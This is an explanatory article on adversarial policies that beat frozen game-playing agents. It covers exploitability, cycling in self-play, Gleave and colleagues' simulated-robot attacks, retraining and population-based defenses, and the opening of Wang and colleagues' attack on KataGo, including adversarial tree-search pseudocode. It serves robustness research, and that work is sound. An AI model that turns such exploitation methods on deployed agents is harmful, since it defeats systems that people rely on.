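# Adversarial policies that defeat superhuman game-playing agents

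## Self-play, imitation and why strong players were expected to be hard to exploit

An adversarial policy, or adversary, is a game-playing agent trained to beat one particular opponent, called the victim. The victim has finished training and no longer learns. The adversary wins by provoking the victim's mistakes and does not need to play the game well. Research on such agents began in 2019 with simulated robots and became widely known through the board game Go.

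KataGo, a free and open-source Go program, plays far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The same adversary then played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and was ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, also beat the adversary, which looks paradoxical because KataGo would easily beat that novice.

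### Best responses and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A policy, or strategy, is a rule for choosing moves in every situation that can arise, possibly with some randomness. Write u(σ, π) for the average payoff to a player who uses policy σ against an opponent who uses π. A best response to π is a policy σ that maximizes u(σ, π). Two policies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the same payoff, called the value of the game, and a player who uses an equilibrium policy gets at least that value on average against any opponent.

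Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this standard:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v^*$$

Here v* is the value of the game to the player in σ's seat. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines the same shortfall as the value of the game minus what the victim's policy earns against its worst-case opponent, averaged over the two seats.

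Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of exploitability. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0 by symmetry. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this player, paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.25, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25 per round. Only a player who mixes all three moves equally has an exploitability of zero.

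A best response to one player need not do well against any other. In this example, the player who always chooses paper loses every round to scissors, so its exploitability is 1, four times that of the player it beats.

Timbers and colleagues point out that in games that end in a plain win or loss, a strong chess program with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest also looking at how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win. The same consideration applies to Go, where perfect play is out of reach. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weak spots, but nobody knew how hard they would be to find.

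Nobody can compute the exploitability of a Go policy exactly, because finding an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree. According to Timbers and colleagues, this is barely feasible for the simplest variant of two-player Texas hold'em poker, which has about 10^14 decision points, and Go has around 10^170. Researchers instead search for an opponent that does well against the policy. The amount that opponent scores above the value of the game is a lower bound on exploitability, because a best response would score at least as much.

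### Self-play can go in circles

In self-play, an agent improves by playing against current or past copies of itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the simplest version, which trains a new agent that beats the current one, replaces the current agent with the new one, and repeats.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the first agent in that loop plays rock, the second learns paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each agent beats its predecessor, so the training record shows steady success, but every agent has an exploitability of 1.

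Fictitious play, an older procedure that George Brown introduced in 1951, gets around this cycling problem. Each player chooses the best response to the overall mix of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved the same year that in zero-sum games the players' average behavior converges to equilibrium. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Yuanhao Wang (2025) gives the exact sequence of moves in rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and break ties in a fixed order: one round of rock, three of paper, five of scissors, seven of rock, and so on. The runs keep getting longer, but the proportions of the three moves even out over time.

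| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.0022 |

The guarantee covers the average over all rounds. At any given moment the player is in the middle of a long run of one move, and an opponent who knew that would win every round. Robinson's theorem does not cover a Go program that plays with one recent network rather than a mixture of all its versions so far, as Go programs normally do.

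Convergence can also be very slow. In rock-paper-scissors, reducing exploitability tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds, and Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that this rate holds for zero-sum games in general. Wang refuted the conjecture with a game of ten moves per player, in which the same reduction takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that no convergence rate given by a fixed power of the number of rounds holds for every game. In one of their examples, which has 76 moves per player, a tenfold reduction takes about a hundred million times as many rounds. These games were built to be difficult, and convergence may be faster in Go. Still, a proof that idealized self-play eventually converges is little help in predicting how far a real training run will get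 before its budget runs out.

### The rules of Go and how a program chooses a move

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group comes off the board.

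An eye is an empty space that a group completely encloses. The opponent can play inside a one-point eye only as the final move of a capture, after filling all the group's other liberties. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, or "alive", because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group that cannot avoid eventual capture is "dead", even while its stones are still on the board. A single mistake about whether a large group is alive or dead can decide the game.

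Go's ko rule prevents endless repetition. When a player captures one stone and recapturing at once would restore the previous position, the opponent must first play elsewhere, usually making a threat that the player has to answer. Long fights can develop around such a point.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores a point for every crossing they occupy or surround, and White receives a bonus for moving second, called komi, which is typically 7.5 points. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs play each other under Tromp-Taylor rules, which omit this step and count nearly every stone left on the board as alive.

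KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in 2017. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a single neural network that takes the position as input and produces two main outputs. One branch of the network, called the policy network, gives each legal move a probability. The other, called the value network, estimates the chance of winning.

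Tree search combines the two. Starting from the current position, the program grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each step begins with a walk from the root of the tree. On its own turns the program follows the move c with the highest score on this formula, which Wang and colleagues give in their review of the method:

$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n(c)}$$

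V̄(c) is the average estimated chance of winning over all the positions examined after move c. P(c) is the policy network's probability for the move, N counts the positions examined from the current point onward, n(c) counts those that follow move c, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns the same rule applies with the signs reversed. When the walk steps outside the tree, the program adds the new position, evaluates it with the network and updates the averages along the path. At the end it generally plays the move it has examined most. The number of positions it examines per move is called its number of visits.

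A hypothetical example shows how the network guides the search. Let N be 101 and α be 1. Move A has an average value of 0.55, a policy probability of 0.6 and 60 visits, so it scores 0.55 + 0.6 × 10/61, or about 0.65. Move B has a value of 0.50, a probability of 0.02 and one visit, so it scores 0.50 + 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.60. The next visit goes to A. If B is the only move that saves the game, the program will explore it late, and even then the value network has to evaluate the position correctly or the search has to reach the capture.

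Search still adds a great deal of strength. Wang and colleagues estimated that the KataGo network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search, at about 2,738 points on a rating scale where the best human then stood at 3,845, and reaches about 4,500 with 512 visits. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined some 16,000 positions a second in Go, so a few hundred visits is relatively little search. The rating estimates rest on a chain of results between different programs and assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

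### Training to win and training to imitate

A policy network can learn from two quite different sources. Go programs took their knowledge first from databases of games, in AlphaGo, and later from self-play, in AlphaGo Zero, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts. The formula for the error that training reduces can be the same in both cases:

$$L = -\sum_{m} \pi(m) \log \hat{\pi}(m)$$

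The sum is over the legal moves m, where π̂(m) is the network's probability for move m and π(m) is the target. The difference is where the target comes from.

In self-play, KataGo's policy network learns to match the results of the program's own tree search. If the search gave a move 70% of its visits, the network learns to give that move a probability of about 70% before any search. This improves the next search, which then provides a better training target. The value network learns to predict who won. KataGo started from random play and used no human games, and its training teaches it to win against a copy of itself.

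In imitation training, the target for each position puts all its weight on the move that a person actually played. Minimizing the error over a large collection of games therefore maximizes the probability of the recorded human moves. If 60% of players in some position choose a sound move and 40% choose a blunder, the network that minimizes the error gives the blunder a probability of 0.4. The error does not depend on who won the game. A program trained this way is optimized to play like the people in its data, whatever their level.

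Self-play provides little information about who is winning. Wu notes that the policy target gives a rich distribution over moves at every turn, while the outcome target gives one win or loss per game. If the network evaluates a group as safe and the group dies, it takes many such games for the network to learn which part of the board caused the loss. KataGo therefore also learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game, which links the error more directly to the misjudged stones. But this correction can only come from games in which the misjudged group dies, so a mistake that neither copy of the program ever exploits produces no signal.

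### The case for trusting self-play

In self-play, the opponent tries to win and gets stronger as the agent does. If the opponent finds a weakness, the agent loses games and learns to correct it, so the easy exploits should be gone by the end of training. A similar idea has had some success with image classifiers, where training on deliberately misleading pictures makes them harder to fool, though it takes a lot of computation. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, describe the simulated robots they attacked as trained by self-play to be robust to opponents. Those robots had practiced against randomly chosen old versions of their rivals, a step toward fictitious play.

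Theory also gave some reason to expect that agents trained by self-play would be hard to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, states that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess and Go, where both players see everything. In games with hidden information, it may oscillate and leave a policy that is easy to exploit. These proofs concern idealized learners. Results against people also supported the expectation. ELF OpenGo, which KataGo later surpassed, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30.

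Balduzzi and colleagues set out the main objection in January 2019. Self-play relies on the assumption that a new agent which beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. That holds in a transitive game, where A beating B and B beating C implies that A beats C. In the simplest transitive games, every agent has a rating, and the difference between two agents' ratings determines the expected result between them. The Elo system used in chess and Go works this way, computing the probability of a win from the rating difference alone. No set of Elo ratings can describe the novice, the adversary and KataGo, because the novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game in a broad class splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and that training which ignores the cyclic part may improve an agent against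 one opponent while making it worse against another.

Research on poker had already shown that head-to-head results can fail to reveal how exploitable a program is. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) examined leading programs from an annual computer competition. The top three finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Lisý and Bowling then built an attacker that knew its victim's strategy, inferred which cards the victim might hold and looked just one action ahead. It won several big blinds per hand. Folding every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand, so by this measure the tested programs were worse than a player who always folds.

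Poker has hidden information, though, and Balduzzi and colleagues themselves associated strategic cycles with games that have hidden information or simultaneous moves. They listed chess and Go among the successes of self-play, so it was reasonable to think that the objection did not apply strongly to Go.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) generalized this idea in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* into the hypothesis that a game's strategies form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to everyone, very wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

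"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has a wide middle, where many strategies beat one another in cycles. The proof relies on players using their early moves to send messages. If each fills half of a Go board in an order that encodes an identification number, both then know whom they face and can follow a prearranged table of who resigns. Half a board carries about 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, all of them useless for ordinary purposes.

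The narrow top is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is weaker. The researchers sampled roughly a thousand agents for each of several board games, mostly search programs with different depths and random seeds, and found that the cyclic clusters were largest at middling strength. For Go they used a 3-by-3 board. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in games between people on the website Lichess, where cycles were most common at middle ratings and rarer among the strongest players. Neither sample was likely to contain an adversarial policy, because none of the search programs had trained solely to beat one of the others, and people who play on a public website meet many different opponents.

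Czarnecki and colleagues also say that real games are less orderly than the neatest form of the hypothesis, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one and a beginner could never defeat a superhuman program. Their proof for the general case concerns whole clusters of strategies, which leaves room for individual upsets. A year earlier, Balduzzi and colleagues had made the related point that an agent that looks outclassed in a finite sample may still belong to a cycle that nobody has observed yet.

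In May 2019, before the spinning top model was published, Gleave and colleagues reported one such cycle among simulated robots. The robots played games based on soccer and sumo wrestling, sports that do not seem to resemble rock-paper-scissors because professionals reliably beat amateurs.

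## 2019 to 2022: simulated robots beaten by opponents that fall over

In one of the games in Gleave and colleagues' experiments, a humanoid robot has to run past another to reach a finish line. The blocker they trained as an adversary drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner usually falls over before the two touch. The adversary wins 86% of its games this way, while a normal blocker trained by self-play wins 47%.

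### What the attacker can do

Earlier attacks on game-playing networks had changed the victim's input directly. In 2017, for example, researchers showed that small changes to an image's pixels could make a trained player choose bad moves. Attackers can rarely edit a victim's input this way outside the laboratory. A pedestrian can affect a self-driving car's camera image by walking in front of the car, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels. Similarly, a financial trader can place orders that show up in a rival's market data without being able to alter anybody else's orders.

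Gleave and colleagues gave their attacker only the powers of an ordinary opponent. It controls one player's body in a two-player game and can play the victim as often as it likes. It cannot read the victim network's weights or activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes to reach a decision. The victim is fixed, which they consider realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

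Freezing the victim makes the attacker's task much simpler. In the full game, the next state s′ depends on the current state s and on both players' actions, a_α for the adversary and a_ν for the victim. A function T gives the probabilities of the possible next states, and R_α gives the adversary's reward. Since the victim always draws its action from the same policy π_ν, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment, like friction or gravity. The two-player game then reduces to a learning problem for a single agent, with these transition and reward functions:

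$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

The chance of reaching a given next state is an average over everything the victim might do:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

For robots, whose actions vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral. The adversary is trained to maximize its expected total reward, $\sum_t \gamma^t R'_\alpha$, where the discount factor γ = 0.99 gives later rewards slightly less weight.

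For example, when the victim is the rock-paper-scissors player who favors rock, the reduced problem has one state and three actions, and a learner that tries each move often enough will settle on paper. The learner cannot end up cycling between strategies, as it can in self-play, because the victim's strategy never changes. The robot version is much harder. The attacker does not know π_ν, so it cannot work out T_α even with perfect knowledge of the physics and has to learn by trial and error.

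### The games and the attack

The games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robotics. Bansal and colleagues created them in 2018 and released trained players, which Gleave and colleagues used as victims.

| Game | Bodies | How to win | Victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| You Shall Not Pass | Humanoid | The runner has to reach the finish line, and the blocker has to prevent it | 1 |
| Kick and Defend | Humanoid | The kicker has to put the ball between the goalposts, and the goalkeeper has to prevent it without straying from the goal | 3 |
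| Sumo Humans | Humanoid | Each wrestler has to remain standing after the other has fallen | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | Four-legged "ant" | As in Sumo Humans | 4 |

Each player receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of its opponent's joints. Under the original sumo rules, a match was a draw if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss, so that an adversary could win without contact.

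The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm that raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and limits how much the policy can change in one update. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Nothing in the reward encouraged it to fall over or confuse its opponent. The researchers trained five adversaries per victim from different random starting points, kept the best one and played 1,000 games for each pairing.

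In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalkeeper also stays on the ground. It wins 93% of its games, compared with 80% for a normal goalkeeper, according to slides from a later talk by Gleave and colleagues. In sumo, an adversary that lies down loses immediately, so it kneels in a stable position at the center of the ring. One victim falls over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary wins only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal wrestlers do. The attack was thus most reliable where the rules did not restrict the adversary's posture.

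### Why the victims fall

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar behavior would defeat the victims, using one opponent that moves at random and a lifeless one that applies no force to its joints. Both won less than 1% of their games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so unfamiliar behavior alone does not beat those victims. A lifeless blocker presumably ends up on the ground too, which suggests that the adversary's exact posture matters. In Kick and Defend, however, these opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of their games, so the victim's general fragility probably accounts for part of the adversary's success there.

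The adversary might also win by physically getting in the victim's way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the victim, replacing the opponent's joint positions in the victim's input with fixed values typical of the start of a game. The adversary played exactly as before, and the victim could still trip over its body. In You Shall Not Pass, the masked runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, compared with 14% for the normal runner. The normal runner therefore loses mainly because of what it sees, not because the adversary obstructs it or has become a good blocker. The trend was similar in the other games but less clear.

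Masking makes the runner weaker against a normal blocker, which wins 78% of its games against the masked runner, compared with 47% against the runner that can see. The adversary therefore beats the normal runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the masked runner, which beats the adversary. Self-play is supposed to avoid such cycles. An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average for having extra information, since it could always ignore it. But the runner had learned to rely on its opponent's position, which helped against normal blockers and hurt against the adversary.

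Gleave and colleagues also suspected that the attack gets easier when the adversary controls more of the numbers in the victim's input, as seems to be true of attacks on image classifiers. The opponent's joint positions take up 24 of those numbers in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, and the adversaries did much worse in Sumo Ants. This fits the hypothesis, but the test is weak because a four-legged body is also harder to topple than a two-legged one.

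A later experiment avoids that problem. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) used a game called Simple Push, in which two agents move around a plane with two landmarks. Only the defender knows which landmark is the real target, and the aggressor tries to get close to the target while keeping the defender away. The original attack failed in this game. Czempin and Gleave then let the players send each other tokens that affect neither movement nor score, so a perfect player would ignore them. The attack succeeded with 50 or 100 possible tokens but failed with 10. Because the bodies and physics were the same in every case, this is better evidence that additional inputs give an attacker more to exploit.

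Finally, Gleave and colleagues recorded the activations of 128 units in a victim's network while it played a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model to them, a mixture of 20 overlapping clusters. They then used the model to compute how probable the activations caused by other opponents were. The adversary's were the least probable, but the random opponent's were only slightly more probable, and the random opponent hardly ever wins at You Shall Not Pass. Unusual activations therefore cannot fully explain the adversary's success. In Sumo Humans the measure was even less informative, because normal opponents that had not been used to fit the model caused activations as unusual as the random opponent's.

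### Retraining the victim

An obvious fix is to keep training the victim against the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, this fine-tuning cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. However, a runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Training against both kinds of opponent reduced this loss, but the normal blocker still won 57% of its games, about ten percentage points more than before the fine-tuning.

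The protection did not extend to new adversaries. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. According to the slides, one of them won 88% of its games against a retrained runner and 76% against the original. The new adversaries lie flat on the ground and trip the runner, whereas the first one had won without contact. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because the retrained runner was apparently harder to confuse. They suggested training victims against a growing pool of varied adversaries.

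### Stronger attacks and a smaller original effect

*Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) added a term to the adversary's objective that favors causing large changes in the victim's next action through small changes in what the victim observes. The resulting adversaries won about 60% of games in You Shall Not Pass and 100% in a simulated game of Pong, compared with about 50% and 90% for the original attack when the researchers reran it.

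That 50% is far below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported against the same runner. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the random starting conditions of training. They averaged over eight runs, while the 86% comes from the best of five. An attacker can train several adversaries and keep the best, but a single run will often produce one that does only about as well as a normal blocker.

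Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, also got a win rate of about 50% from the original attack. When they hid this weaker adversary from the runner, the runner's share of wins and draws rose from 48% to 97%. So the finding that the adversary works through the victim's observations holds up better than the originally reported win rate.

Guo and colleagues' own attack maximizes the difference between the adversary's expected reward and the victim's. This is equivalent to the original attack in a strictly zero-sum game, but not in a game like StarCraft II, where players also earn intermediate rewards, such as for collecting resources, and an adversary can raise its own score without hurting the victim. In StarCraft II, the new attack won 98% of its games, compared with 31% for the original. Masking raised the StarCraft victim's share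 of wins and draws only from 2% to 24%, a much smaller improvement than the runner's, so this adversary may simply have been a better player.

In Guo and colleagues' version of Sumo Ants, a player that falls out of the ring without touching its opponent gets a draw. Their adversary learned to exploit this rule by jumping out on purpose, and it avoided defeat in about 88% of games. Hiding the adversary from the victim made almost no difference, as one would expect, since the trick does not depend on the victim's behavior.

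The two groups of experiments also differed in how much the retrained runner forgot about playing normal opponents. Wu and colleagues' runner beat the adversary in more than 95% of games but won only 16% of its games against a normal blocker. Guo and colleagues retrained their runner on a mixture of games. It won 59% of its games against a normal opponent, almost the same as before retraining, and avoided losing to the adversary in 93% of games. However, Czempin and Gleave point out that Guo and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the retrained victim, a test that the earlier repair had failed.

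Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, had the language model GPT-4o write the adversary's reward function. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o proposed four reward functions, and an adversary trained briefly on each. GPT-4o then used the results to pick the best one and write new candidates. A further training stage focused on moments when a random action by the victim would be especially damaging.

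| Game | Normal opponent | Original attack as first reported | Original attack, rerun by Jiang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues' attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% | 51% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% | 68% | 91% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% | 37% | 65% |

You Shall Not Pass has only one released runner, so its row is the easiest to compare. The other two games have several victims each, and the figures may be for different victims. The gains over the rerun attack are large, but their source is less clear. In sumo, for instance, the adversary receives reward for staying upright and controlling the ring, so part of the improvement may come from ordinary good wrestling.

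### Training against a population

Czempin and Gleave tested a version of the defense that the 2019 experiments had suggested. In their population-based training, a protagonist agent trains against n opponents instead of a single copy of itself. The opponents have the same network design and goal and differ only in their random starting weights. Training alternates between improving the opponents against a frozen protagonist and improving the protagonist against all the frozen opponents. Every agent trains for the same number of time steps, so the total is n + 1 times the protagonist's own.

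They compared this with self-play in Simple Push and in Laser Tag, where two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. The victims trained for 25 million steps, and new adversaries then trained against them for up to 50 million. In Laser Tag, an adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating a self-play victim, and almost twice as many against a victim trained with 80 opponents. This modest gain took roughly 80 times the computation, and larger populations brought diminishing returns.

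The adversaries that kept training in Laser Tag eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. The adversaries' average performance against the self-play victims got worse after about 20 million steps, apparently because their training became unstable. Some self-play victims were also hard to beat from the start. How long an attack takes therefore depends partly on how well the attacker's learning algorithm works, so it is an imperfect measure of the victim's robustness.

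Results were better in Simple Push, where two opponents were enough to make the aggressor much more robust and more than two made no clear difference. New adversaries needed at least as many training steps as the victim to outperform it, and even with twice as many they were not especially strong. Czempin and Gleave think this is because Simple Push allows only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. If so, the number of opponents needed in a complex game would depend on how many distinct strategies it has, which nobody knows for a game like Go.

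### Robots and fighting games in 2025 and 2026

*RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated Unitree G1 humanoids, which have 29 movable joints, to box, and then ran the resulting policies on two physical robots. The system first learns to reproduce about 30 minutes of recorded movements from professional boxers. It then learns tactics through a neural-network version of fictitious play, in which each boxer faces a mixture of its rival's latest strategy and an average of the rival's past ones. The finished boxer won 76% of its simulated bouts against one trained by plain self-play, whose strategies had cycled during training.

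These win rates come from matches between nine training variants, not from matches against an opponent trained specifically to beat the finished boxer. They show that the boxer is stronger than the alternatives but are little evidence of how exploitable it is. Some features of the setup might make an attack harder. A boxer loses as soon as any part of its body other than a foot touches the ground, so an adversary could not win by lying down. The tactical part of the policy also receives only the relative positions of fists and torsos as information about its opponent, so an adversary has fewer inputs to manipulate than if the policy received all the joint positions.

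*Keep on Going* (2025) trains humanoid controllers against a learned attacker that disturbs the robot's sensor readings and motor commands at a few critical moments. This prepares the robot for faulty equipment, but it does not test how the robot reacts to another body that moves misleadingly.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in the video fighting game Street Fighter in which a PPO agent trained against opponents whose policies were held fixed. It eventually won more than half its games against the agents from every competitive training method tested. *FootsiesGym* (2026) describes agents for a simpler fighting game that became more skilled as they trained but failed to keep a high win rate against an opponent that stands still. The kickers that a lifeless goalkeeper could stop had a similar weakness.

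### Were the victims too weak?

The main reason to doubt the wider importance of the robot experiments is that the victims were not very good. The kickers in Kick and Defend scored in only about a fifth of their games against a normal goalkeeper, and some lost half their games to a goalkeeper that did not move. The runner's and wrestlers' networks were small, and the victims did no search before acting. An agent that had mastered its game might have no such weaknesses. The victims had trained for hundreds of millions of steps, but a long training run can still produce a mediocre player.

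Gleave and colleagues listed further limitations in their slides. They had tested only one family of games and only victims trained by self-play. The adversary's actions also affected the victim's input very directly, since moving a joint changes the number the victim receives for that joint. Work on simulated driving has since tested victims that were not trained by self-play. Czempin and Gleave describe 2021 experiments in which Kuutti and colleagues trained adversarial vehicles against driving policies learned by imitation, and the vehicles caused collisions that the policies could have prevented.

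The slides listed attacks on state-of-the-art systems as future work, with Go and chess as possible games. Go was a particularly demanding test because an adversary could influence a superhuman program only by placing stones. In November 2022, Wang and colleagues published the first results of such an attack on KataGo.

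## 2020 to 2022: training an attacker against Go programs, and the passing trick

Go is a harder target than the robot games. A robot's movements vary continuously, so an adversary can often win by causing small changes in the victim's actions. A Go program chooses among at most 362 moves (the 361 intersections and the pass), and a small change in its network's output usually doesn't change the move. The program also searches before it moves, which can correct a bad initial choice by the network. Wang, Gleave and colleagues thought it plausible that a program as strong as KataGo was already close to equilibrium and therefore hard to exploit (*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, 2022, the first version of their KataGo paper).

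### An earlier attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues had already trained attackers against Go programs. In their method, approximate best response, an AlphaZero-style attacker trains against a frozen victim. When the attacker's tree search reaches a position where it is the victim's turn, the search uses the victim's own policy network to choose the move.

They tested the method on games small enough to calculate the best response exactly. Against an opponent that moves at random, the attacker usually earned at least 95% of what a true best response would. They also compared two strategies for Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker. One was a rough approximation of equilibrium and the other always folded. The two had almost identical exploitability (1.01 and 1), but the first was harder for the attacker to learn to exploit.

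In Go, the victims were two agents built on AlphaZero's design, each using 800 visits per move. They differed in how their value networks were trained. The standard agent won only 23% of its games against the variant, but it was harder to attack. The attacker beat the standard agent about 20% of the time and the variant about 40%.

Those percentages turned out to be loose lower bounds. Timbers and colleagues next trained the attacker on a curriculum of increasingly difficult opponents. It started against AlphaZero with one visit per move, then kept training as the visits increased to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. They put the resulting win rate at around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same results as 90% against the victim without search and 65% at 800 visits.

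The victim's strength is unclear. The program is proprietary and has not played KataGo or any human. Wang and colleagues estimated its rating through chains of results against other programs, and the estimate depended on where the chain started. The lowest estimate was 3,174 points, around the top 300 human players, and another was 3,813, just below the best human. A chain through AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol gave the victim a rating slightly above Lee's. The experiment therefore left open whether anyone could exploit a clearly superhuman Go program.

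### The attacker's powers

Wang and colleagues gave their attacker "gray-box" access to KataGo. The attacker can run any position through KataGo's network and see the output, but it cannot read the network's weights. The robot attackers had less access than this, but it is realistic for an open-source program.

According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan and colleagues, 2022) inserts two extra moves into the game history that KataGo receives as input, which no player can do. The moves barely change who is winning, as judged by KataGo with 800 visits, but they make KataGo play badly when it uses 50 visits or fewer. In the altered history, KataGo appears to have just made a strange move itself. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves would have easier ways to win, such as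 making it resign. Their own adversary has to reach unusual positions through legal play, while KataGo chooses its own moves.

They did not count every win over KataGo as an attack, because training a stronger Go program would also produce wins but reveal no particular weakness. They therefore looked for non-transitivity, such as the cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a novice, and the novice beats the adversary. They also tracked how much computation the adversary needed.

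### Victim-play and the curriculum

In self-play, the program makes every move, so its network can learn from both sides. But in victim-play the frozen victim makes half the moves, so Wang and colleagues trained the adversary only on positions where it was the adversary's turn. Otherwise, it would have learned to mimic KataGo.

The adversary's network started from random weights. The rules of the experiment prohibited copying KataGo's weights, and Wang and colleagues also thought that a fresh start would steer training toward finding weaknesses rather than simply producing a stronger Go player. The network was small, with each evaluation taking about 2% of the computation that the strongest victim's network needed. The adversary used 600 visits per move.

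A randomly initialized network loses almost every game against KataGo, so it learns very little from wins and losses alone. The adversary kept KataGo's extra training targets, such as the owner of each point, so it could learn something even from a lost game. It also trained against a curriculum of published KataGo checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages of training. It began against an older checkpoint and moved to a newer one whenever its win rate passed 50%. The first curriculum had six checkpoints, all playing without search, and ended with the strongest network that had a reliable rating at the time.

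### Searching with the victim's replies

KataGo's normal search uses its own network to predict both players' moves. That makes sense in self-play but not for an adversary, whose opponent has a different network. Wang and colleagues therefore changed what happens on the victim's turns. Each visit in the basic version of their adversarial tree search works like this:

```
start at the current position
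while the position is in the tree and the game is not over:
    if it is the adversary's turn:
        follow the move with the highest selection score
    else:
        draw a move at random from the victim's policy network
add the new position, evaluate it, and update the averages
```

On the adversary's turns, the selection score uses the usual formula, except that the counts and averages leave out positions where the victim is to move and the game has not ended. This is presumably because the adversary's network never trained on such positions and would evaluate them poorly.

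A hypothetical example shows why the change matters. Suppose the adversary can play a solid move that gives it a 5% chance of winning, or set a trap. The trap wins if KataGo passes in reply and leaves a 2% chance if KataGo captures some loose stones instead. KataGo's policy network gives the pass a probability of 0.9 and the capture 0.1. Ordinary search favors the replies that are worst for the adversary, so with enough visits its value for the trap falls toward 0.02 and it chooses the solid move. Adversarial search draws the pass nine times out of ten and values the trap at

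$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.902$$

It therefore sets the trap, even though a competent opponent would refute it.

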